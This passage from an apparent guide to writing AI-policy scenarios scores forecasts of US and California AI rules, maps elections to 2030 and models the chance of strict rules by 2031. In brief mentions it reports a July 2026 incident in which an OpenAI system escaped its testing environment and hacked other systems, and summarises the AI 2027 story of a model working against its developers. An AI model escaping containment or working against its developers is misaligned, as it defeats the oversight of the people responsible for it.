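where μ₀ is the vulnerability that exists without such a system and η measures how easily insiders can exploit it. Safeguards lower both. They include limits on how many drafts officials can submit, separation of the reviewers from those who carry out decisions, and quick remedies for abuse.

Peterson concludes that risk rises nonlinearly as AI-run procedures spread. This result assumes that a government extending the system must also make its criteria more uniform, because human reviewers can check only so many doubtful cases. For example, suppose standardisation, s, equals the share of decisions the system handles, x, with μ₀ = 0 and η = 2. The chance of successful abuse under an autocrat, p, is then about 8% when the system handles 20% of decisions, 27% at 40% and 72% at 80%. If s were instead fixed at 1, the figures would be 33%, 55% and 80%, and each further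 expansion of the same size would add less risk than the one before. The paper's "threshold" is the point where p passes whatever level of risk the reader chooses, so it need not be a sudden tipping point.

In the model, standardisation also makes openly illegal acts easier to detect, so the first steps can reduce the total risk. Later steps may increase it, once most open abuse is already difficult and uniform criteria mainly help insiders learn what passes. Peterson acknowledges that clearer criteria could also reduce the number of ambiguous cases, and if they do so fast enough, the danger from further standardisation weakens or disappears.

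The paper's formal account of repair is an example of hysteresis, in which an effect persists after its cause is gone. A budget crisis pushes a government to expand the system, and when the crisis ends, the government's democratic successors reverse only part of the expansion. They stop when further repair no longer seems worthwhile, which may leave the risk above the level they would have chosen at the start. Peterson therefore argues that governments should judge an administrative reform partly by what a hostile successor could do with it.

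Peterson chose the model's equations and did not estimate η or δ from data, but the paper offers predictions that researchers could test, such as incomplete rollback after a crisis. The paper concerns AI in public administration, so it applies to AI regulators only by analogy. The analogy is still useful for the June 2026 order, under which the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists criticises this arrangement because no outsider can catch errors. A future president could inherit it and use it to favour some developers over others.

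### What to record at each reversal

For each reversal in a scenario, the writer should note:

- the date, the legal act and the duties that it ended
- how many specialists stayed, and where the others went
- the budget, leadership and reporting line of every body that survived, whatever its name
- agreements and contracts still in force, with their end dates
- published standards that people still use, and laws elsewhere that copy or cite them
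- what companies had spent, and whether they kept the practice
- powers that a successor could misuse, and who could stop it
- the time and money needed to restore what the government lost

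## How well forecasters anticipated the reversals of 2024 and 2025

On forecasting platforms, volunteers and traders estimate how likely an event is, and scenario writers can use their estimates. Several platforms had questions on the repeal of Biden's executive order, California's SB 1047 and the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, so the accuracy of those estimates can be checked. On Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, people submit probabilities and the site combines them. Polymarket and Kalshi are real-money markets, while Manifold mostly uses play money. A share in such a market typically pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 77 cents implies a probability of about 77%.

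### The Brier score

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of a veto scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the governor vetoes the bill and 0.7² = 0.49 if he signs it. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

Forecasters do best on this measure by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks a veto is 70% likely and reports 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% to look confident would worsen the expected score to 0.25.

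The scores below are partly luck and cannot establish whether any platform is calibrated. A platform is calibrated if, over many questions, the events it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Even if a calibrated platform made 84 independent forecasts of 70%, the share that came true would typically differ from 70% by about five percentage points. There were far fewer than 84 AI policy decisions in 2024 and 2025, and several depended on the same presidential election.

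### The repeal of Biden's order

Metaculus opened *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development...* (2024) a year and a day before Trump revoked the order. On this question, 31 people estimated the chance that the order would "be revoked or materially amended before November 2028". Their combined forecast stood at 88.5% at the end, which gives a score of 0.013. But the question was easy by then, because Trump had won the election, the deadline was almost four years away, and an amendment would also have counted. Some of the remaining doubt may have come from early forecasts that were never updated.

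Traders on Kalshi could bet on a much shorter deadline, the end of April 2025. The market, *Will Trump take down or change Biden's AI order in his first 100 days?* (2024), attracted $38,220 in trades, but it opened four days after the election, too late to help anyone planning in the summer of 2024.

Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting...* (2023) was the most useful question for a planner. It opened on 11 December 2023, nine days after Trump first promised to cancel the order, and concerned whether the reporting duties would still be in place at the end of 2025. Because it was conditional on Trump's election, forecasters could judge the policy separately from the election. It also covered the duties themselves rather than the order that created them, so a new rule with the same duties would have counted as survival. According to the criteria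 in Manifold's copy of the question, the duties to report on training plans, model weights and red-team tests all had to remain, so the question could not distinguish a partial repeal from a full one.

In November 2025, more than nine months after the revocation, the 43 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that the duties would survive at 3%. Manifold's 18 traders put it at 12%, and the 106 forecasters in Metaculus' one-day repeat of the question (2025) put it at 15%. The duties had already ended, so these differences probably reflect how closely people were paying attention.

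Some traders also made forecasts about the institutions behind the order. In September 2024, nine traders in Manifold's *If Trump wins, will the US AI Safety Institute receive an increase...* (2024) gave a 34% chance that Congress would raise the institute's funding for 2026. Its budget was still $10 million in November 2026, which suggests a score of about 0.12. A play-money market with nine traders is weak evidence, but few others were estimating what would happen to a particular institution before the election.

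### Newsom's veto and the next bill

On 20 September 2024, nine days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the 35 traders in Manifold's market *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* gave a 77% chance of a veto, a 17% chance that he would sign the bill and a 6% chance that it would become law without his signature. The combined 23% chance of the bill becoming law was close to the 26% in a separate Manifold market, *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* The veto forecast has a Brier score of 0.053.

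Traders had been much less certain a little earlier. In the forum discussion *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto SB1047?*, someone asked why the market was so high when governors veto only about 15% of bills. One participant estimated 80%, because Nancy Pelosi's public opposition to a state bill was so unusual. Another estimated 60%. Given the veto, the historical rate scores 0.72, the market's 50% scores 0.25, and the two personal estimates score 0.04 and 0.16. Average rates failed here, as they did for Biden's order, because most bills and orders have no prominent opponents.

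The participant who estimated 60% admitted that a bet against the bill was largely an "emotional hedge", which would pay out if the bill failed and disappointed its supporters. A market price can therefore reflect bets that overstate how likely the bettors think an outcome is, particularly when there are few traders.

A prediction market's final price is a poor test of foresight when people can keep trading after the answer is practically known. Struct, a site that displays trades on Polymarket, lists 519 traders and $554,000 in trades on whether SB 1047 would become law by 30 September. The last trades were at about 0.1%, which would earn an almost perfect score, but the market stayed open after the veto in case the legislature overrode it.

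Forecasters were worse at predicting what would follow the veto. One commenter on Manifold expected powerful opponents to get their way again on the next bill. Others debated whether Newsom was asking for a stronger law or a weaker one in his veto message. A year later he signed SB 53, which was weaker than the bill he had vetoed.

Traders had given another bill about even odds of passing. Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* stood at 51% with ten traders in January 2025, and at 52% with 13 traders in mid-September, about two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. The price may have barely moved over those eight months because nobody was watching the market.

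### The moratorium on state laws

Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation...* (2025) opened on 6 June 2025, two weeks after the House passed the moratorium. It covered any budget bill with a moratorium of any length on enforcing state and local AI rules. The last crowd forecast was 3%, unchanged for a month, so it almost certainly dates from after 1 July, when the Senate removed the moratorium. Metaculus's *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI moratorium provision...* (2025) opened on 30 June, the day before the Senate vote, and had 19 participants.

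Traders who bet against the moratorium were right, but not always for the right reason. In Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* (2025), which had 61 traders, one argued that passing it would mean effectively ending the filibuster, the practice behind the Senate's 60-vote hurdle. Budget bills are exempt from that hurdle, but a Senate rule restricts what they can contain, so Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition for broadband money. The moratorium fell because a political deal collapsed when Marsha Blackburn changed her mind. A scenario writer who relied on the trader's argument would have been watching for a procedural ruling instead.

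If the Senate had passed Cruz's rewrite, two forecasting questions about the moratorium could have had opposite answers, because they defined it differently. On Good Judgment Open, a moratorium tied to federal money counted. In Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?* (2025), the person running the market decided that a provision would count if its penalty was severe enough to work as a ban, but not if it merely discouraged state rules. On 27 June, four days before the vote, that person added that $500 million per state was too little and that $40 billion might be enough.

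One published prediction anticipated the next attempt to curb state laws but overstated what it would do. According to State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?*, the 2025 edition of its yearly report predicted that Trump would issue an executive order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Trump signed an order within two months, but it directs government lawyers to challenge state laws in court rather than banning them. The prediction also combined the order with the court ruling, so readers could not tell how likely State of AI considered the order by itself.

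### Scores for the 2024 and 2025 questions

| Event | Platform | When people made the forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President revokes or amends Order 14110 before November 2028 | Metaculus | Final forecast, after the election | 88.5% | Yes | 0.013 |
| Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Manifold | 9 days before | 77% | Yes | 0.053 |
| SB 1047 becomes law | Manifold | 9 days before the veto | 26% | No | 0.068 |
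| California passes an AI safety bill in 2025 | Manifold | About 8 months before | 51% | Yes | 0.240 |
| California passes an AI safety bill in 2025 | Manifold | About 2 weeks before | 52% | Yes | 0.230 |
| Reporting duties survive to the end of 2025 | Metaculus | 9 months after the revocation | 3% | No | 0.001 |
| Reporting duties survive to the end of 2025 | Manifold | 9 months after the revocation | 12% | No | 0.014 |
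| Senate passes a moratorium in a budget bill | Good Judgment Open | Almost certainly after the vote | 3% | No | 0.001 |

The scores cannot be used to rank the platforms, because the forecasts date from irregular times before their outcomes. A fair comparison would use the same intervals for every forecast, such as 90, 30 and 7 days before the outcome. The lowest scores belong to forecasts made when the answer was nearly certain. Only the four California rows, which cover two decisions, test whether forecasters could predict a decision that was still open. Forecasters did well on the veto but no better than chance on the decision that followed.

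### What experts expected

Experts widely predicted the repeal of Biden's order, but mostly after the election. Improve the News' *Will Trump Rescind Biden's 2023 AI Safety Order?* lists 17 dated statements. Only two came before the vote, and both were promises: Trump's own in December 2023 and the Republican platform's in July 2024. Twelve came between the election and the inauguration, including Samuel Hammond's prediction of a "day one repeal". Predicting repeal by then took little skill, because Trump had already promised it and could do it with a signature. The other three statements are dated after the revocation.

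One of the late statements, dated 27 January 2025, expresses doubt that the administration could eliminate the order completely. This was wrong about the order itself but more accurate about the work done under it, since agencies kept their chief AI officers and NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI remained in use.

*One Year Into Biden's AI Order* (Wang, 2024), published six days before the election, was the best attempt to work out the effects of a repeal. Wang separated tasks that agencies had already completed from those with later deadlines, and judged the later ones most exposed, including work on labelling digital content, technical standards and new research institutes. She also noted that a separate budget office memorandum gave the chief AI officers some protection, and they did survive. Trump revoked the order two days before its 450-day deadline, which was one of the deadlines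 she had listed.

Commentators knew much less about what would replace the order. Nine days after the election, Mintz's *AI Under a Second Trump Administration* (2024) noted that Trump had given no details of his AI policy beyond the repeal, and inferred from his record that he would take a deregulatory approach. In January, the Washington Examiner's *Biden AI legacy could present next test for Trump and Musk* described Trump's alliance with Elon Musk, who had supported SB 1047, as a source of uncertainty. Two days after the order was revoked, the legal alert *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025) said the revocation was expected but the fate of individual projects was uncertain.

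The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, published *Trump's Big, Bold AI Gamble* (2025) on 24 January. Its author, who had predicted the repeal and argued for it, wrote that "few forecasted just how stark the contrast has been". The evidence is mostly about tone and business, above all a $500 billion investment plan that OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House the day after the inauguration. A forecast of whether Trump would revoke the order could not have captured that. The remark is also one supporter's impression, and it doesn't show that people who tried to forecast the size of the change got it wrong.

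### The partial turn back of 2026

Before 2026, forecasters saw some chance of stricter federal policy, but the questions concerned compulsory rules. Metaculus asked whether the United States would mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029. The forecast fell from 35% in September 2025 to 25% in November, with just over 100 forecasters each time, in the months before the White House became more interested in testing models.

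A similar question covered 2026 alone. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute...* stood at 37% in early January with only three traders. A Yes required a law or executive order that imposed a new safety requirement on private companies because of a model's general capabilities. After the White House said in May that it was studying a system for vetting new models, one Manifold trader, who made estimates with a language model, moved from 12% to 45%. By July, a month after Trump signed an order for voluntary cooperation, the 820 forecasters in Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute...* were at 21%. The low figure was reasonable, because neither that order nor the September accord imposed a requirement, but a planner who took it to mean that little would change would have missed most of what happened.

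Polymarket had a question closer to the White House plan, but it opened on 4 May 2026, after news of the plan (Prediction Market Starter Kit, *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by...?*, 2026). The next day, traders gave an 18% chance of a federal review process by 31 May (Orrery, *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by May 31?*, 2026). By 13 May the price on Struct was 11%. No order came by the deadline, so the two forecasts score 0.032 and 0.012. These good scores were partly luck, because Trump cancelled the signing planned for 21 May after lobbying in which David Sacks and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg played key roles, according to Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026).

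Trump signed the order two days after the deadline. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) described the White House as reversing course, but traders were unsure whether the order counted. On 3 June, the day after the signing, Polymarket's version with a 30 June deadline was trading on Struct at about 25%, and in mid-June it was at 27%. The rules excluded non-binding statements, and most of the money was evidently bet against a voluntary scheme qualifying. The 3 June price was also based on very little money, since two accounts were repeatedly trading about $1 at a time.

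In June, the administration's export restrictions led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model. Kalshi then reported a 57% chance that Anthropic would restore access before 1 July. After this example, traders took the possibility of a repeat seriously. In July, a Polymarket question on whether the government would remove public access to another major model by the end of the year stood at 44% on Orrery.

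### Using published probabilities in a scenario set

A writer should ask for the chance of a reversal separately for each possible election winner. Suppose two candidates are equally likely to win, and one would have a 90% chance of revoking a rule while the other would have a 6% chance. The overall chance of revocation is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 48%. If the first candidate wins and revokes the rule, the 48% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.27 (lower is better), slightly worse than a guess of 50%, even though the reasoning about policy was sound. The conditional forecast of 90% scores 0.01. The 48% figure also isn't the chance of revocation under either winner, so it doesn't fit either of the scenarios the writer has to portray.

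Each forecast of a repeal needs to be paired with forecasts of which duties will remain. For a reporting rule, these might cover whether companies still have to report test results, whether the government can obtain a model before release, and whether a company may refuse. Asking about each duty separately allows for partial survival, which Metaculus's all-or-nothing criteria did not. The writer should also settle the definitions before lawmakers start to compromise, and record the date of each forecast and how many people made it.

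Forecasts should leave some probability for changes that nobody has asked about. If a writer gives a rule a 60% chance of staying as it is, a 30% chance of repeal and a 10% chance of becoming stricter, setting aside 20% for other changes reduces these figures to 48%, 24% and 8%. The 20% is invented, but the writer can improve on it by listing the questions that were open on 1 January of an earlier year and counting how many of that year's main policy changes they covered. For 2026, a question about compulsory safety rules would not have covered the voluntary access scheme, the September accord or the restrictions on Fable 5.

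## Placing elections and leadership changes in a scenario timeline

A branch point is a dated event in a scenario after which the story can continue in different ways. Changes of government are the easiest branch points to find, because constitutions and election laws set most of their dates years ahead. But many changes of government don't affect AI rules, and several shifts in AI policy since 2023 were not scheduled in advance.

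### Choosing branch points

The scenario writer first lists every scheduled transfer of power before the scenario ends, then works out what each new office-holder could do to the rule and by what legal route. A new French president, for example, would control only one of the 27 governments' votes on EU law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces Trump's departure from Biden's approach through an action plan, an executive order and a set of legislative recommendations. None of these needed a vote in Congress, so the relevant office was the presidency.

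An election or leadership change should get its own branch if the result is in doubt, the likely winners would treat the rule differently, and their decisions could take effect before the scenario ends. The US midterms of November 2030 don't meet the last condition in a scenario that ends that December, because the new Congress first sits in January 2031. Writers have to apply these conditions strictly, since five two-way branches already produce 32 paths.

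The writer then adds triggers that have no set date, such as accidents, court rulings, scandals, changes of adviser, and the death or resignation of a leader. In July 2026, for example, an OpenAI system broke out of its testing environment and hacked into other systems. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill, unveiled that week, that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. On 23 July a bipartisan group also proposed the FRONTIER Act, a bill on audits and incident reports for the largest developers. The Office of Congressman Obernolte published a colleague's statement that cited that week's escape as a reason to support the act.

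Some of the work behind the FRONTIER Act predated the incident, however. Its main sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, had released a draft on audits and transparency on 4 June, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. A writer who puts an accident into a scenario should therefore check which drafts legislators already have.

A scenario timeline also has to include events without fixed dates, such as serious incidents. If these happen independently at an average rate of one a year, the chance of at least one in the two years from January 2027 is 1 − e⁻², or about 86%. Most paths should therefore contain an incident, and it is more useful to branch on whether it happens before or after an election. An accident in October 2028 would probably become a campaign issue. If it happened in February 2029 instead, the president would have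 nearly four years to act but may not yet have appointed the officials who would respond.

### A calendar to 2030

| Date | Place | Event | Route to AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 January 2027 | United States | New Congress | Statutes, budgets, hearings, confirmation of nominees |
| 4 January 2027 | California | New governor | Signing or vetoing changes to SB 53 |
| April 2027, with any run-off two weeks later | France | Presidential election | France's vote on EU law |
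| Autumn 2027 | China | Communist Party congress | Choice of party leaders |
| March 2028 | China | First session of a new National People's Congress | Choice of state leaders; statutes |
| 7 November 2028 | United States | Presidential and congressional elections | None until January |
| 3 and 20 January 2029 | United States | New Congress, then new president | Statutes; executive orders, appointments and vetoes |
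| June 2029 | European Union | European Parliament election | Amendments to the AI Act; approval of the next Commission |
| By 15 August 2029 | Britain | General election | A bill on the most powerful models; the AI Security Institute's remit |
| Late 2029 | European Union | New Commission | Proposals to amend the AI Act; enforcement |
| 5 November 2030 | United States and California | Midterm elections; election for governor | None until January 2031 |

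The American election dates are fixed, but the British date is only the latest that an election can be held, and the governing party can replace the prime minister without a general election. China's party congresses normally meet every five years, but the party announces the exact dates only shortly beforehand. China's leaders could also stay in office, since the country removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018.

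The United States, the EU and Britain could all get new leaders in 2029. Because American pressure affects the other two, a writer should not treat these leadership changes as independent branches. The EU's delayed duties for high-risk AI systems should have begun by then, so the next Parliament would be changing rules already in force.

A fuller list would include American state elections. Illinois has joined California and New York in passing a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and a governor or legislature in any of the three could start to change its state's rules without waiting for the federal government.

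### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. Their Senate majority is 56 to 44, according to The Irish Times' *Chuck Schumer defeats Chris Van Hollen to keep US Senate Democratic leadership* (2026). Control of Congress lets them investigate, influence spending, pass bills and block presidential nominees (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Trump's executive orders stay in force, and he can veto any federal legislation (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*).

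The number of Republican votes Democrats need depends on whether Trump vetoes the bill. A united Democratic party needs four Republican senators to reach the Senate's 60-vote threshold. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. Democrats would then need eleven Republican senators and, if they reached 261 House seats, the top of the morning-after projections, 29 Republican representatives. Trump could also let a bill become law by leaving it unsigned for ten days, not counting Sundays, while Congress is in session. He might do this to avoid endorsing a popular law or being blamed for stopping it.

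A change of leader can matter without a change of party, as the contest to lead the Senate Democrats shows. On 19 November Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to the two rivals, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, asking for a "day-one plan" for regulation and a select committee on AI. He also wanted the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human control (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). According to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026), Van Hollen replied with a plan for compulsory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for developers and a joint committee of both chambers.

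Schumer won on 1 December, and both men said they were ready to work together (ABC News, 2026). A majority leader largely controls which bills reach the Senate floor, and Schumer had named the effect of data centres on household energy costs as one of his priorities. His victory may therefore affect how soon the Senate takes up model testing. It probably doesn't need its own branch, because the same senators will vote on the same bills.

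### Three federal bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
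| Sponsors | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Compliance with government safety standards |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

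MONITOR comes closest to a licensing system. Hashim and his co-authors think it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, which is voluntary on paper. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had already praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies. His office announced the bill on 3 December, in a release that Targeted News Service carried.

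The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. Evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and again before release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, which would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. The bill also includes civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

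Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If it became law in March 2027, most measures would start in September 2028, two months before the presidential election. If it became law after 20 July 2027, they would start under the next president. Duties that have not begun are easier to postpone or cancel, as the EU and Colorado showed, so a four-month delay in Congress could affect how long the law lasts.

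The bills' treatment of state law has changed since summer. The original FRONTIER Act would have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September ARI (2026), an advocacy group, and its allies urged senators not to give up strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Trahan's revision would leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined it, although he and Trahan argued in June that a lasting AI policy had to be "written by both parties".

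### The prospects for a law in 2027

The morning after the midterms, Hashim (2026) predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act would pass in the first few months of 2027, with tough safety standards and compulsory testing and approval of the most powerful models. He expected it to be easy to find four Republican senators to support the bill, because the industry's political committees had done badly and the Republicans' defeat would embolden the party to oppose Trump. He also thought Trump might sign it if he blamed his advisers for the defeat and AI companies softened their opposition in preparation for a Democratic president, though he added that nothing was certain with Trump.

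Reuters was more doubtful in *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (AsiaOne, 2026), which gives any such legislation "steep odds" while Trump is president, because he has repeatedly dismissed compulsory rules. The previous Congress's record is also discouraging, since *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. That is weaker evidence about 2027, because the Republican leaders who controlled the floor at the time will have lost it.

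Dropping preemption may also make the four Republican votes harder to find than Hashim supposed, unless negotiators put some of it back. Many companies and Republicans wanted federal rules mainly because those rules would replace state ones, which the current bills no longer do. By early December, only one Republican had publicly backed any of the three bills.

A law could still pass in two other ways. Democrats could attach AI provisions to a bill that Congress must pass each year, such as a spending bill, or a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, described both to Reuters and called legislation much more likely than people expect.

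A writer should treat passage by both chambers, a signature and the start of the duties as separate events with different probabilities. Hashim's forecast mainly concerns passage. All unfinished bills lapse when the old Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The first dated evidence will be whether the new versions keep their Republican backer, gain others or restore preemption.

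### The likely candidates of 2028

*Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) profiles eight possible candidates. The Republicans are Vice President JD Vance, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Florida's governor Ron DeSantis. The Democrats are Gavin Newsom, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Jon Ossoff, Kamala Harris and Pete Buttigieg.

Vance has the clearest record against regulation. He believes strict rules would help China and protect large AI companies from smaller competitors. When the companies' leaders called for government oversight in September 2026, he said it felt like a "Trojan horse". He also distrusts large corporations, so he might support measures other than licences or compulsory tests against the biggest developers.

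Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, which suggests that he would accept the FRONTIER Act more readily than MONITOR. His position may be shifting, though. *2028 Democrats like Newsom and Pritzker lean in on AI safety* (Curi, 2026) reports that Newsom issued a new executive order on AI in September and that JB Pritzker, the governor of Illinois, is moving in the same direction. Harris, as vice president, announced the creation of the US AI Safety Institute in 2023, so she has reason to restore its independence.

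Candidates write their positions for primary voters, and later events can make those positions outdated. In *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton 2026), the scandal over sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China has made an issue that was already central to the race even more important. In the same series as Stokel-Walker's profiles, the Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran urges his party to respond to voters' worries with safeguards.

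The parties' 2028 nominations are therefore branch points too. A scenario set with room for three presidents could include a Democrat, a Republican close to Vance's position and a Republican critical of the industry. If there is room for only two, the set should drop whichever Republican differs less from the Democrat on the rule under study.

### Where *AI 2027* branches

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known story about advanced AI that gives dates for its events. Its main branch point is a decision by a committee of company and government officials, not an election. In October 2027, after a whistleblower reveals evidence that the leading company's newest model is working against its developers, the committee decides whether to keep using the model or slow down. The story has a separate ending for each choice.

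In the slowdown ending, the vice president easily wins the November 2028 presidential election. The election comes after the decisive choice and mostly continues the arrangement the committee made. In the race ending, officials come to depend on AI advisers during 2028, so a new president would have little independent power.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario on the AI Futures Project's blog, describes competition among several AI systems with conflicting goals, whereas *AI 2027* concentrates on one leading American system. The main difference is again in the technology rather than in who wins office.

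No election decides the outcome of *AI 2027*, but the speed of progress it assumes determines which president is in office for the most important decision. That decision comes in October 2027, under the president who took office in January 2025. If progress were 16 months slower, the same evidence would appear in February 2029, and a new president with new advisers would have appointed the government's members of the committee. A user of the scenario can test a plan by moving the branch point to that date and asking whether the committee would still choose the same way.

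### A tree for strict rules in 2031

A probability tree combines a branch in Congress with one at the presidential election. Suppose a planner wants to estimate the chance that strict federal rules for frontier AI will be in force on 1 January 2031. The figures here are illustrative. By 20 January 2029, the probability is 0.5 that strict rules rest on a statute, 0.25 that they rest on an executive order, and 0.25 that they do not exist.

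A government hostile to strict rules takes over that day with probability 0.4. A president of either party could be hostile. If each party has an even chance of winning, and 70% of possible Republican presidents and 10% of possible Democratic ones would be hostile, the probability is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4.

A hostile government undoes a statute with probability 0.2 and an order with probability 0.8, while a friendly one keeps existing rules. If there are no rules, a friendly government creates them with probability 0.7 and a hostile one never does.

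| Situation in January 2029 | Probability | Chance of strict rules in 2031 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 0.50 | 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.92 | 0.460 |
| Executive order | 0.25 | 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68 | 0.170 |
| No strict rules | 0.25 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.105 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.735 |

If the chance of a hostile government rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the three branches give 0.88, 0.52 and 0.28, and the total falls to 0.64. In general, the total is 0.925 − 0.475h, where h is the chance of a hostile government, so each ten-percentage-point increase in h lowers the total by 4.75 percentage points.

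The planner should also vary what happens in Congress before the election. Someone who shares Reuters' doubts might lower the chance of a statute to 0.2 and raise the chance of no rules to 0.55. With h back at 0.4, the total drops 15 points to 0.585, compared with a drop of 9.5 points from the less favourable election. On these figures, a company planning for 2031 learns more from whether Congress passes a law in 2027 or 2028 than from a moderate change in the presidential odds.

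The total also hides how often rules are removed or introduced. The chance that strict rules exist falls only from 0.75 in January 2029 to 0.735 two years later because the two kinds of change nearly cancel out. A hostile government removes existing rules on 12% of paths (0.5 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.32), and a friendly one introduces strict rules where there were none on another 10.5%. Strict rules stay in place throughout on only 63% of paths. Someone building scenarios from the two totals alone would have no reason to include a reversal.

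The tree's weakest assumption is that friendly governments keep their rules, since Trump cancelled a signing of his own order and the EU postponed duties it had recently adopted. If a friendly government has a 0.1 chance of undoing existing rules, the total becomes 0.69. The tree also assumes a hostile government is equally likely to win on every branch, although an unpopular law could help its opponents and a serious accident could hurt them. A planner who expects either effect should use a different value of h for each row.

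### Whether AI will move too fast for elections to matter

The strongest reason to doubt a timeline built around elections is the pace of AI development. Hashim and his co-authors consider the 18-month wait the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. The Office of Congressman Whitesides describes a bill that, in response, would have the federal AI testing centre monitor how far AI systems are developing their successors. If AI systems start doing this much faster in 2027, a president who takes office in 2029 may inherit a situation that ordinary rules can no longer change.

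This objection makes later elections matter less to the scenario and those already held matter more. Whoever holds office when a capability appears will decide how to respond, and until January 2029 that means Trump, with the new Congress from January 2027. The record of 2026 supports giving the executive more weight when events move quickly. The White House had a signed order about two months after Mythos was announced, while the bills that followed July's hacking incident had not become law by December.

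Elections can also affect decisions before the winners take office. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the midterms, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development. Hashim predicts that companies will soften their lobbying because they expect a Democratic president. If they do, the 2028 election will have influenced policy in 2027.

The pace of AI also depends on politics. The SAFE AI Act would let a regulator limit the growth of capabilities, so an election that led to such a law could slow AI enough for later elections to matter. The objection is most convincing if governments cannot slow development at all because developers hide their progress or move their work abroad.

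A planner can include the objection by assigning a probability, say 30%, to AI making ordinary rules ineffective before January 2029. The tree then applies to the other 70%, so the chance of strict rules that still have an effect in 2031 is 0.7 × 0.735, or about 51%. The 30% case needs its own scenario, with branch points tied to what AI systems can do and the officeholders on that date listed beside each one.

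## Writing reversals into scenarios defined by their end state

A timeline with elections and branch points is too long for many scenario sets. A ministry may want five futures of two pages each, all set in 2030, so that officials can work through them in a morning. The writer can show policy changing direction within that format in five ways: add an axis for stability, write two routes to the same end state, list possible moves between scenarios, add a reversal to every scenario as a stress test, or build one scenario around instability.

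### An axis for stability

An axis for how strict the rules are in 2030 does not distinguish a law that has been in force since 2026 from one that legislators repealed and then passed again. A separate axis for stability would show the difference. Its two ends need definitions that different readers would apply in the same way. For example, one end could cover scenarios in which the main rules for frontier models change direction at most once before 2030, and the other could cover scenarios in which they change direction at least twice.

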